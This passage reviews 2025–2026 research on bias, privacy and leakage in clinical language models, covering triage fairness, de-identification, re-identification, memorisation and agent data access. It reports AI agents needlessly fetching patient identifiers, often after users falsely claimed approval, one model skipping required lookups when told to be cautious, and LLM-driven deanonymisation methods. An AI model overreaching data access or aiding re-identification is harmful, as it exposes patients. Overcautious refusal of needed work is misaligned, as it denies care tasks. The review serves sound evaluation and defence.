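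Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Clinicians wrote one neutral case for each of four conditions that attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then added up to 21 stigmatising phrases that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, without changing the vital signs or laboratory results. Each version came in 128 combinations of name, age, gender and other details. The model chose one of four treatment plans. The most dismissive plan scored 0, the two middle options scored 50 each, and the fullest scored 100.

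Stigmatising sentences shifted all nine models towards less treatment. One sentence was enough for a significant shift, and adding more increased it. Sentences that doubted the patient's symptoms had the largest effect. Fibromyalgia was the most affected condition, perhaps because no blood test or scan can confirm it, so there is little other evidence for the model to use. Qwen and DeepSeek shifted most and GLM least.

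The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's demographics, but the comparison is uneven because a stigmatised note could contain 21 altered phrases, while the demographic changes affected only a few words. Some of the phrases also changed the facts. "Sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", which describes a bigger problem. The UT Southwestern study has the same flaw. It found that stigmatising phrasing did 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more damage than neutral phrasing, but one of its pairs compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". These describe different patients, and the second has a fresh risk of overdose and infection and should, if anything, be seen sooner.

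It is also an assumption that less treatment means worse treatment. For sickle cell pain, the largest dose of a strong opioid got the top score, but the patients were invented, so there are no outcomes to show whether that dose was right. UT Southwestern's evidence of harm is better, but Huang and colleagues tested newer models and kept the medical measurements fixed.

They also gave each model a questionnaire meant for clinicians, about how much it respected the patient and how likely the patient was to ignore medical advice. Scores fell for every model and every condition. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model's underlying representation of the patient is degraded. This goes well beyond the evidence, because a model that has just read that a patient is "noncompliant" will naturally rate him as likely to ignore advice.

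Six of the models ran with reasoning off and the other three at the lowest reasoning setting. Setting reasoning to the maximum reduced the shift but did not remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, and Huang and colleagues suggest that models struggle to recognise stigmatising language. That may be true only of models not trained for the task. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, a small Llama model trained for it was 97.2% accurate on intensive-care notes and 97.9% on notes from another health system. Rewriting a stigmatising note without losing facts is harder than finding one, but a hospital could at least show the flagged passages to staff.

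Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) reports that models also produce stigmatizing language themselves as they reason about real patients. If that language gets into a summary, it can influence the next person or model that reads it.

### Details that stand in for race or income

A *proxy variable* is a detail that gives information about something else. Insurance type is related to income, and a postcode may be related to race. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested 32 of them on gpt-4o-mini with 220 emergency visits. For each variable, Zhang wrote a favourable sentence and an unfavourable one, such as "has comprehensive private insurance coverage" and "is uninsured and reports delaying care due to cost concerns". For three-quarters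 of the variables, the two sentences led to significantly different average triage levels.

Many of those differences may be medically reasonable. Someone who left hospital within the past two weeks, or who uses drugs, can be at higher risk than the vital signs suggest, and "delaying care" means that the illness has had longer to develop. More troubling, some variables moved the level in the same direction whether the sentence was favourable or unfavourable, so the model was reacting to the topic itself. This also casts some doubt on tests that compare a labelled patient with an unlabelled one, as the 2024 version of the Omar study did, since mentioning a patient's housing at all may suggest that it matters. Comparing two labels, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

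Ambulance arrival shows why deleting race is not enough. In the Boston records, White patients were more likely than Black patients with the same triage level to arrive by ambulance, and gpt-4o-mini treated ambulance arrival as a sign of greater urgency. If $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the shares of two equally sick groups who come by ambulance, and $\Delta$ is how much ambulance arrival raises the chance of an urgent level, the gap between the groups is

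$$(q_a - q_b)\,\Delta$$

Suppose 40% of one racial group and 30% of another arrive by ambulance, and that ambulance arrival raises the chance of an urgent level by 10 percentage points. The first group then gets 10 more urgent levels per 1,000 patients, even though race is not an input to the model. The mechanism is sound, but Zhang did not measure this gap directly, and the test sentence combined ambulance arrival with another factor, "delays in obtaining transportation".

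A counterfactual pair cannot detect this kind of bias either, because both versions of the patient arrive by ambulance and swapping race leaves that proxy unchanged. The tester has to compare real groups of patients who turned out to be equally sick. Deleting the proxy as well as race would discard useful information and still leave many other proxies, including the way a patient writes, which affected women's results in Gourabathina and colleagues' study.

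Wang and colleagues found another way race can affect decisions after it is deleted from the text. In their main experiment, five copies of a model discussed each case before a final step combined their views into one decision. Removing every demographic word from the text that reached the final step did not change the gap, because race had already influenced the copies' ordinary-looking triage levels and test orders. Telling the final step to be fair did not change the gap either. A hospital that removes race has to do so before the first model reads the note, and even then it removes only the direct effect.

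### Patients who write in other languages

UT Southwestern's finding on language concerns a detail in an English record, not what happens when a patient writes to a chatbot in Somali. In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 28,800 items in 15 languages, grouped by how much text is available for training. The high-resource group includes English, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, the middle group is Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, and the low-resource group is Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali.

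One task added a risk factor to a question and then cancelled it, so the answer should have stayed the same. All 13 models were less consistent in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. On a scale where 1 means the two answers match in meaning, the score fell by 0.02 to 0.04 for the three proprietary models, by about 0.07 for the four large open ones, and by 0.08 to 0.11 for the small and medically trained ones. Another task measured how often a model expressed uncertainty when it should have. Phi-4-mini did so 91% of the time in the mid-resource languages and 25% in the low-resource ones, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 91% to 84%. A clinic that picks a small model because it can run on local computers may therefore get one that gives confident answers in its patients' language when it should express uncertainty.

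Ghosh and colleagues conclude that performance falls steadily from high- to middle- to low-resource languages, but their tables don't consistently show this. On the test for gender stereotypes, seven of the 13 models did better in the middle group than in the high-resource group. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57% in the high-resource group and 84% in the middle group. Grammar probably explains some of this, because the test counts how often a model fills a blank with a gender-neutral word, and Bengali has no separate words for "he" and "she". The consistency scores have a similar problem, since the software that judges whether two answers mean the same thing may work less well in Hausa than in English.

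The drop in the low-resource languages is still the most consistent result in the benchmark. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, GPT-4o wrote the questions, and none of the tasks compares the triage levels a model assigns to the same patient described in two languages. A simple test would be to have the same 500 notes professionally translated and compare their triage levels with those for the English originals.

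### Are clinicians any fairer?

Human triage, which these models would assist or replace, is far from equal. Zhang cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff assigned the wrong triage level to about a third of high-urgency patients. Black men were 41% more likely to be under-triaged than White women. For example, if staff under-triaged 10% of White women, they would under-triage about 14% of Black men.

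Race-swap tests on models show a bias in the opposite direction, towards more urgent care for Black patients. The two biases would not necessarily cancel out, because the human figure compares different real patients and the model figure compares two versions of the same note. The human bias also makes nurses' decisions a doubtful standard for scoring models, since a model that corrected the bias would score lower.

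Stigmatising language affects clinicians as well as models. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which physicians who read stigmatising notes treated patients less aggressively than those who read neutral ones. UT Southwestern draws the same parallel, using the example of patients whom staff call "frequent flyers". The models may therefore be no worse than people in this respect, but one model can process every note in a hospital system, and it would make the same errors on every shift.

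The most direct comparison is in *Evaluating the potential impact of AI on urinary tract infection diagnosis* (Iscoe, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared an AI model with a stand-in for physicians' diagnoses across combinations of patient attributes. The model had fewer missed and fewer unnecessary diagnoses in every group, but it did not clearly reduce the differences between groups. Its accuracy varied less between groups than the stand-in's (0.039 against 0.080, as a share of the average), but a second measure of diagnostic performance varied more (0.48 against 0.33), and the uncertainty on all four figures was wide. The excerpted results concern a risk model for one condition, so they are at best weak evidence of how a language model would perform at triage.

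Hospitals may also be choosing between a language model and older prediction software. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 15 language models with 16 older kinds of model on hospital records in *ClinicRealm*. DeepSeek-R1, with no training for the task, used notes from the first 24 hours of a stay to estimate each patient's risk of death. When a patient who later died was paired with one who survived, it gave the patient who died the higher risk in 90.75% of pairs. The best older model, which was trained for the task, did so in 87.97%. On structured data such as laboratory values, older models trained on the full dataset still did best.

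A model without local training might be fairer in one respect, because it has not learned a hospital's own habits about whom to admit or test. It could equally have biases from its general training text. To tell whether it is fairer than a locally trained model, a hospital would need both models' error rates for each group of patients, since average accuracy doesn't show differences between groups.

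### Groups with little evidence

Most tests change one attribute at a time, although every patient has several. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, and tested combinations of sex and race in emergency triage. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* has a design worth copying. It gave Chinese models 19 cases in all 32 combinations of sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and ran every prompt 25 times. This design lets a tester see whether being both poor and uninsured has a larger effect than the two separately would suggest.

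Transgender and nonbinary patients are hard to study with outcome data. Wang and colleagues used only the races in the hospital's records and two sexes, because an invented identity has no real outcome to check against. Some of the largest shifts in the Omar vignettes were for LGBTQIA+ labels, and these results are among the hardest to verify.

Children are mostly missing from this research too. *Same child, different risk* deals with childhood obesity, but the emergency records behind the main triage studies come from adults. None of the results above concern patients with disabilities or speakers of different dialects of one language. Both could matter because a patient who cannot speak clearly may have a triage note with little detail, and a model may misread a symptom described in dialect.

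EQUITRIAGE, *Disparity Laundering*, the proxy-variable study and part of the UT Southwestern study all use records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, which are unusually easy for researchers to obtain. This research has largely left out patients at rural hospitals and at nearly all hospitals outside the United States.

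## Can patients be identified from the records used to train a model?

Researchers can get the Boston records easily because the people who prepared them removed names, dates and other details that could link a record to a person. This is called *de-identification*, and hospitals and companies often do it before they train a model on patient notes. Even after de-identification, the remaining text may identify a patient, and a model trained on it may reveal something from that patient's record.

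### The 18 identifiers and the expert's opinion

US privacy law restricts the use of *protected health information*, meaning health information that someone could link to an identifiable person. The restrictions end once a hospital has de-identified the data. One way to do so, called Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household. They come from the text of the rule, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*:

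| Type | What the hospital must remove |
|---|---|
| Names and places | Names; any area smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live there |
| Dates | Every part of a date about the patient except the year; ages over 89 |
| Contact details | Phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses |
| Personal numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers |
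| Machines and internet | Vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, web addresses, IP addresses |
| The body | Fingerprints, voiceprints and similar; full-face photographs |
| Everything else | Any other unique number, characteristic or code |

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining text could identify someone. According to the US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, removing the 18 identifiers is not enough if the hospital knows that a record describes the patient as a former president of the state university. "Newark, NJ" may stay in the text if nobody can tell whether it is the patient's home or the site of a car crash. A hospital can satisfy the rule even if it knows that researchers have identified people in similar data, because knowing about such studies does not count as actual knowledge.

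The alternative is expert determination, in which someone with statistical expertise assesses the data and documents why there is only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone. HHS doesn't define "very small" with a number, and says that both methods leave some risk. Ontario's privacy commissioner uses a threshold of 0.09, or about one chance in eleven, according to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026). Some experts put an expiry date on their opinion because computing power and public data change.

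### How many identifiers the tools find

Finding identifiers in free text is hard even for people. In a 2008 study cited in *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019), 14 clinicians marked up 130 notes by hand and found between 63% and 94% of the identifiers.

Current tools mostly perform better. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) combined fixed rules, a model trained on clinical notes and the language model Gemma 4, all running on one workstation so that no text left the site. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with older tools on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital.

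| Notes | Tool | Identifiers found | Share of removals that were identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes | Burkin's full combination | 98.9% | 54% |
| Nursing notes | The same without the clinical model | 96.5% | 83% |
| Nursing notes | Stanford/Penn de-identifier | 96.1% | 64% |
| Children's cancer notes | DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 70% |
| Children's cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88% |
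| Children's cancer notes | Stanford TiDE | 75.9% | 80% |

The tools that find the most identifiers also tend to remove the most ordinary text. TiDE normally works from a list of each patient's real details. Palacios and colleagues withheld that list to make the comparison even, so TiDE would do better in a hospital than it did in their test.

The overall percentages don't show how detection varied by kind of identifier. Dates, which are easier to spot than names, made up 72% of the identifiers in the Texas notes. Sonnet 4.6 found 96% of all identifiers but only 93% of names. Many of its misses were local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital. When the researchers listed four kinds of local identifier in the prompt, the model found 48 of 61 identifiers it had previously missed, and its detection rate for names rose to 97%. Some of those names belonged to staff, which Safe Harbor does not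 require a hospital to remove.

The answer keys also miss some identifiers. The language models removed 414 items that the Texas annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and found that all were real identifiers. Marking those terms throughout the ten worst notes raised the count from 1,531 to 1,758, so the original key had missed at least 13% of the identifiers in those notes. A published figure of 98.9% therefore covers only the identifiers that someone had already found.

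Results also transfer badly between hospitals, so a hospital needs to measure the miss rate on its own notes. Burkin cites a tool trained on a different collection that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Asking the same language model to check its own work didn't help either, because it threw out about a quarter of the true identifiers. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues warn that papers on language models often report near-perfect de-identification but have problems with reproducibility and usefulness.

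### One missed identifier in a thousand

Burkin's discharge summaries contain about 59 identifiers each. If a tool misses one in a thousand, and the misses are independent, the share of summaries with at least one miss is

$$1 - 0.999^{59} \approx 5.7\%$$

In a release of 100,000 summaries, about 5,700 would still contain an identifier. At the 98.9% rate from the nursing notes, nearly half would contain one. The real number of affected summaries would be lower in both cases because misses tend to cluster: a tool that misses an unusual surname once will often miss it again.

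Most of these leaks would not identify anybody. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, point out that part of a name or a date of birth is seldom enough to identify someone. But one rare full name exposes everything else in the summary, and a hospital cannot take back a file that others have copied. A partial remedy is to replace identifiers with invented ones instead of blanks, so that readers can't tell a missed real name from the fake ones.

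### Identifying a patient without a name

Even if a tool removed every listed identifier, the medical facts would remain, and a combination of ordinary facts can identify one person. HHS cites an estimate that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together are unique for over half of US residents. Replacing the date of birth with the year and the ZIP code with its first three digits lowers the share to 0.04%. This is why Safe Harbor removes so much detail about dates and places, but it leaves diagnoses, operations, jobs and life events.

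In a region of a million people, about 500,000 are male, and perhaps 6,000 of those are 58 years old. If a note about a 58-year-old man also mentions a condition that affects one person in 10,000, the expected number of matches is below one, so the patient is probably the only match. The usual measure of this risk is *k-anonymity*. A record is k-anonymous if at least *k* people share the details that an outsider could know. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* simulated the gradual disclosure of such details for synthetic patients. By the end, 79.9% of the patients were in groups smaller than five. Reaching that point took a median of seven disclosures, or four when the rare facts came first.

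Real patients have been identified from their hospital records. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital discharge data from Washington State that contained the hospital, diagnosis and attending doctor but no patient names or addresses. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named people to their records.

According to HHS, a patient can be identified from a unique record only if there is also a source that contains names, such as a voter register or a news report, and a way to connect that source to the record. Making that connection used to take a skilled person many hours, but language models have greatly reduced the effort.

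### Language models that look for the person

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on patient notes, in *Paradox of De-identification*. They used a standard tool to remove the identifiers from 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They then trained BERT, a small older language model, to guess six facts about each patient from the notes, including sex, borough and type of insurance. Finally, they searched the patient database for people who matched the guesses and picked one at random.

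The model recovered patients' sex more than 99.7% of the time, as expected, since Safe Harbor does not require removing it. When predicting a patient's borough, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 59 from the diagnosis alone, 78 from the de-identified note and 83 from the original note. Jiang and colleagues take the small gap between the last two scores as evidence that removing identifiers hardly helps, but the gap might also mean that the original notes seldom say where a patient lives.

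The whole attack picked the right patient at most 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate for guessing. At that rate, an attacker would correctly identify about 170 patients in a collection the size of the Boston intensive-care records. But the attacker would need the hospital's full patient database and would not know which guesses were right. Jiang and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because a real attacker may know more about a patient, though such an attacker would also rarely have the database.

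Newer models can search the web and judge their own answers, which removes part of that difficulty. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) stripped identifying details from the profiles of 338 online forum users. Their agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), agents identified 79.2% of people from a few film ratings, compared with 56.0% for the classical method.

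Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, came closest to testing de-identification. They gave 15 model configurations 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. The best five configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. The six strongest search-enabled configurations were right on 89% to 97% of the answers they marked as high-confidence, so an attacker could discard the less confident guesses. Masking names and similar terms gave little protection. In a sample of interviews that the models could identify, at least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of them after masking.

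None of these agents was tested on patient records, and the people in the tests had posted a lot about themselves online. The forum users in the test by Lermen and colleagues had even linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. Most patients have no public page that lists their operations, so the agents would probably identify a much smaller share of people from clinical notes. The patients most at risk are those whose illness or injury was reported in the news and those whose relatives or colleagues already know some of the details.

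A hospital can try to re-identify patients itself before releasing any documents. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* describes a method that simulates an attacker and gives each document a shortlist of people that contains the true patient with a chosen level of confidence. If the shortlist has only three names, the hospital can withhold the document or remove more identifying details. The confidence level holds only for attackers like the simulated one.

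Ford and colleagues argue that the risk is very low when de-identified notes stay in a secure environment, where approved researchers work under supervision. This argument is good for research but weaker for training a model that will later leave the environment, because the model may contain parts of the notes.

### Prompting a model with a known record

*Memorisation* means that a model has retained specific training records in a form that someone can recover or detect. A tester can look for it by giving the model the start of a training record and checking whether it produces the rest.

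*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested this on EHRMamba2, a model that reads health records as sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests, not free text. The researchers, based largely at MIT, removed from each patient's prompt any code directly tied to a sensitive condition, generated many continuations, and flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them.

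The model flagged no patients when given only their age. When given the first 50 codes of each record, it flagged 202 patients for mental illness (72% correctly), 162 for substance abuse (58%) and 23 for infectious disease (41%). An attacker would therefore already need to know a good deal about a patient. The continuations closest to the real records consisted mostly of routine laboratory tests with normal results.

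A model may correctly guess a patient's diagnosis from general medical patterns rather than from a memorized record. One prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another prompt described a 48-year-old who went to the emergency department after falls and soon went home, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues regard the second case as suspicious because the prompt contained no clear sign of alcohol. But falls are more common among heavy drinkers, so a general pattern could explain this prediction too.

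One way to check whether a model is recalling one person or applying a general pattern is to change a personal detail, such as age, and run the prompt again. If the prediction disappears, the model may have been recalling one person. In the two reported examples, the prediction held for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. The check is imperfect because a change in age can also alter the prediction for medical reasons. It would be better to compare the model with a copy trained without that patient's record. If the copy makes the same prediction, the model has not disclosed anything about that person in particular. Retraining for every patient would take far too much computation, but a tester could train a few models on different random halves of the data.

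The researchers also prompted the model with diagnoses that appear only once in the training data, since those patients are the easiest to identify. Two of these diagnoses led to sensitive predictions. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because both codes, for dependence on sedatives and for a mild manic episode, practically name the sensitive condition.

There is less evidence on models that read clinical text. An early study was Eric Lehman and colleagues' *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021). According to Tonekaboni and colleagues' summary, simple prompts failed to extract patients' details, but more advanced attacks might succeed. Aljohani and colleagues cite later work in which the medical language model Medalpaca retained sensitive data from its training. Failing to extract patients' details is weak evidence that a model has not retained them, because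 the tester may have used the wrong prompts.

### Planting invented patients

Planted records avoid the problem of telling memory from medical knowledge. Before training, the developer adds notes about patients who do not exist, for example "Tamsin Orrell, door code 4471". No other source could have taught the model that number. After training, the tester has the model score all 10,000 possible codes and sees where the planted one ranks. *The Secret Sharer* (2019), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, turns the rank into a measure called exposure:

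$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible codes}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the planted code})$$

If the model has not memorised the planted code, the code will typically rank near 5,000 and have an exposure near 1. If the code ranks first, its exposure is 13.3, the maximum for 10,000 codes.

The developer can plant some notes in the training data once and others ten or a hundred times. Repetition matters in medicine because staff copy text from one note to the next, and a model memorises repeated text more easily. Only whoever trains the model can run this test, so a hospital that buys a finished model has to ask the vendor for the result.

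### Membership inference

*Membership inference* tests whether someone can tell that a given person's record was in the training data. Models tend to predict text they were trained on better than new text, so an attacker scores how well the model predicts the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the score is high. If the model was trained only on records from patients of an HIV clinic, membership reveals the diagnosis. Removing names does not prevent this attack. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) found that de-identified clinical notes were still vulnerable to it.

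Average accuracy is a poor way to judge a test of whether a person's records were used to train a model. Suppose an attacker has records for 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data, and can use either of two tests.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Members it detects | 60% | 2% |
| Non-members it wrongly flags | 40% | 0.01% |
| Accuracy on equal numbers of each | 60% | 51% |
| Members flagged | 600 | 20 |
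| Non-members flagged | 39,600 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.5% | 67% |

Test B exposes 20 people with two-to-one confidence, even though its overall accuracy is close to chance. Test A is more accurate but reveals almost nothing about any one person. Testers should therefore report the share of members detected at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.01%.

Tonekaboni and colleagues compared scores for 10,000 records and found no significant difference between members and non-members, even when they used a long stretch of each record. This is reassuring about the typical patient. But a test like B would hardly show up in such a comparison because it affects so few people, and the researchers recommend also examining the risk to individuals.

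### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits in advance how much any one patient's data can affect the trained model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ only in whether they include one patient, and let $M$ be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

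$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Anything the model might reveal is at most about $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as it would have been without a given patient's record. The model can still learn that smoking causes lung cancer and apply that to a patient who smokes, because it would have learned the link from other patients' records.

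The definition also limits membership inference. Leaving out $\delta$, the share of members detected can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate.

| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Most members detectable at a false-positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.011% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% |

Test B detects 2% of members at that rate, which is impossible if $\varepsilon$ is below about 5.3. The formula allows this result when $\varepsilon$ is 8, although real attacks often detect fewer members than the limit permits. "Trained with differential privacy" is therefore nearly meaningless without the value of $\varepsilon$. It also matters whether the guarantee covers a whole patient or a single note, since a single-note guarantee gives much less protection to someone with 30 notes. Either guarantee gives almost no protection to a detail that appears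 in many patients' notes, such as a doctor's phone number.

In practice, the developer caps the effect of each patient's data on every training step and adds random noise. As Aljohani and colleagues note, this can make the model less accurate, especially for small groups. To see why, suppose a hospital publishes how many patients in a group had a complication, using $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It would add noise that averages about 10 patients in size. That moves the complication rate by 0.1 percentage points in a group of 10,000 but by 20 points in a group of 50, which makes the smaller group's figure useless.

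Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that training with differential privacy reduced accuracy more for groups with few examples, such as darker-skinned people in a test on photographs of faces. Patients with rare diseases also make up few of the examples in medical records. They are the easiest to identify and so have the most to gain from the protection, but a model trained this way will learn the least about their illness.

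## Can a system reveal patient information while it is in use?

A model can reveal a patient's record even if the record was not in its training data, because the hospital gives the model records to work with. Suppose the record of the 58-year-old man with chest pressure shows treatment for cocaine use two years ago. Cocaine can cause heart attacks and affects which drugs are safe to give him, so the triage assistant should mention this history to the nurse. If the same information reaches his employer, it is a serious privacy breach, even though it is correct.

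### Who receives the information, and why

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, a flow of information breaches privacy when it departs from the norms of its setting. For example, a clinician may discuss a patient's illness with colleagues who are treating that patient, but not with other colleagues. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* (Chim, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms the sender shares it.

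A test of a running system has to specify a recipient and a purpose for every case, because otherwise there is no correct answer to score against. Access rules based only on job titles also ignore purpose, so a nurse's login may open any chart on the ward, including a neighbour's. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes software that checks the recipient, the patient and the terms of sharing outside the language model, because a model, unlike a fixed rule, may decide the same case differently at different times.

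### Following one record through the assistant

The man's information passes through seven steps between the nurse's keyboard and the nurse's screen.

| Step | What can leak | To whom | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival note | Private facts about other people, such as a brother's illness | Anyone who later reads the chart | Add such facts to test notes and search the output for them |
| Prompt | Text left over from the previous patient | The next patient's nurse | Run two invented patients in a row and search the second answer for details of the first |
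| Record retrieval | Another patient's file, or more of the right file than the task needs | The nurse and every later step | Create two patients with the same name and check which files the software fetches |
| Outside tools | A name or diagnosis inside a search query | The company that runs the tool | Capture every outgoing query |
| Model provider | The whole prompt, including the fetched records | The provider's staff, or anyone who breaks into its systems | Inspect what leaves the hospital and check the contract on storage |
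| Logs | Copies of prompts and answers | Technical staff and software suppliers | Search the logs for planted details, then search again after the deletion date |
| Output | A fact that the reader has no reason to know | Whoever sees the screen, message or letter | Send the same request from users in different roles |

A tester who reads only the answers would miss most of these leaks.

### Records that the assistant opens but never mentions

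The risk at the retrieval step grows when the model is an *agent*, meaning that it chooses which tools to call. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave five models 100 artificial patient records and three tools, one for medical history, one for laboratory results, and one for identifiers such as the patient's name, address and social security number. Every identifier was invented, so a program could search for it in the answers. Five of the nine tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers, while the other four, such as looking up an insurance number, did.

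DeepSeek V4 Pro fetched identifiers in 24% of trials on the tasks that didn't need them, Qwen3.6-Plus in 19% and GPT-OSS-120b in 11%. In about half of the trials where a model fetched identifiers, none appeared in its answer, so only the record of tool calls would show the lookup.

Most of these lookups happened when the user pushed for the data. Plain requests led to needless lookups in at most 1.3% of trials, compared with 43% to 76% when the user falsely claimed that someone had approved the access. A system should therefore take a user's permissions from the login, not from anything the user types.

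Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched identifiers needlessly. GPT-5.5 did so in 21% of trials when it was instructed to gather everything, in 0.5% when its instructions didn't mention privacy, and in none when they restricted access. But when Opus was instructed to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, it skipped 15% of the lookups required in tasks that needed identifiers, an error that a test counting only needless lookups would miss.

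A needless lookup matters even when the nurse treating the man already knows his name, because whatever the assistant fetches also goes to the model provider and into the logs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that judging every lookup is stricter than US law, which exempts treatment from its rule on using the minimum necessary information.

Checking each lookup before it ran nearly solved the problem for DeepSeek. Lee and colleagues took 1,356 needless lookups and 3,832 necessary ones that DeepSeek had proposed, and tried three ways of screening them:

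| Who decides | Needless lookups allowed | Necessary lookups blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek itself | 12 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 22 |
| A fixed rule for each type of task | 0 | 0 |

The fixed rule was bound to score perfectly because it used the researchers' labels for which tasks needed identifiers. The two models were also given the criterion behind those labels, so they would probably do worse in a hospital that has no written criterion. An assistant that only does triage could go without the identifier tool, but it could still see names in the text of old notes, which the experiment did not include.

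### Details from another patient

Some systems show the model other patients' records as examples. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, tested this on 100 chest X-rays with LLaVA-1.5, an older model that reads images. For each X-ray, software found three similar images from other patients and gave the model the reports on those images. In 95% of the model's own reports, at least eight words in a row came from another patient's report and did not appear in the correct one. The longest copied passage was 70 words. The model put phrases such as "right breast is absent" in reports on the wrong person, which is a medical error as well as a leak.

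None of the reports written without examples contained such a passage. Idoko and colleagues conclude from this that the copied text is more than shared medical phrasing. This does not quite follow, because a general model would not produce a hospital's stock phrases unless the examples contained them. Some of the 95% may therefore be harmless boilerplate. The study was also a small pilot, and newer models may copy less.

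The triage assistant avoids this risk if it fetches only the man's own files, which requires the software to identify him correctly. Tests can easily leave this step out. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that read and write in a medical record system, loads each test server with only the relevant patient's record. This suits a test of clinical skill, but the agent has no chance to open someone else's chart. *MedBeads* (2026), a design for storing records for AI use, rejects links that lead outside the requested patient's files, but its developers describe complete separation as a goal they have not demonstrated.

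The review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* also warns that a shared assistant can leak information between patients when it keeps text from an earlier session. None of these works measures how often a hospital system confuses two patients, so a hospital would have to measure this itself.

### Private details in notes and answers

Patients often talk about other people. The man might tell the nurse that his chest started hurting after a row with his boss, who is being treated for depression. The note should mention the row but not the boss's depression.

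Chim and colleagues tested whether six models from 2024 would include irrelevant private information in clinical notes. They started with transcripts of ten role-played visits and added private facts about a relative, friend or colleague that had nothing to do with the patient's care. They varied each visit across six relationships and seven topics, such as mental health, religion and politics, which gave 420 transcripts. When simply asked for a clinical note, the models included some of the private information in 7% to 36% of notes. When told to include only what was relevant to the patient's care, they did so in 2% to 33%.

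The models mostly gave the right answer when asked directly whether such information belonged in the record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right every time, yet it leaked information in 13% of its notes without the privacy instruction and 6% with it. A questionnaire about privacy is therefore a poor substitute for reading the notes. This one was also easy to pass because the correct answer was always "no". With the instruction, none of Sonnet's notes named the other person or gave their relationship to the patient, so its remaining leaks were vague. A separate editing step reduced leaks further, but only when the researchers explained what privacy meant in that setting.

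Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *MedPriv-Bench*, looked at sensitive facts about the patient. They added details such as homelessness, suicidal thoughts or drug use to published case reports, then wrote medical questions that a model could answer better by using them. An answer counted as a leak if it revealed any added fact. An instruction to protect privacy helped some models and not others:

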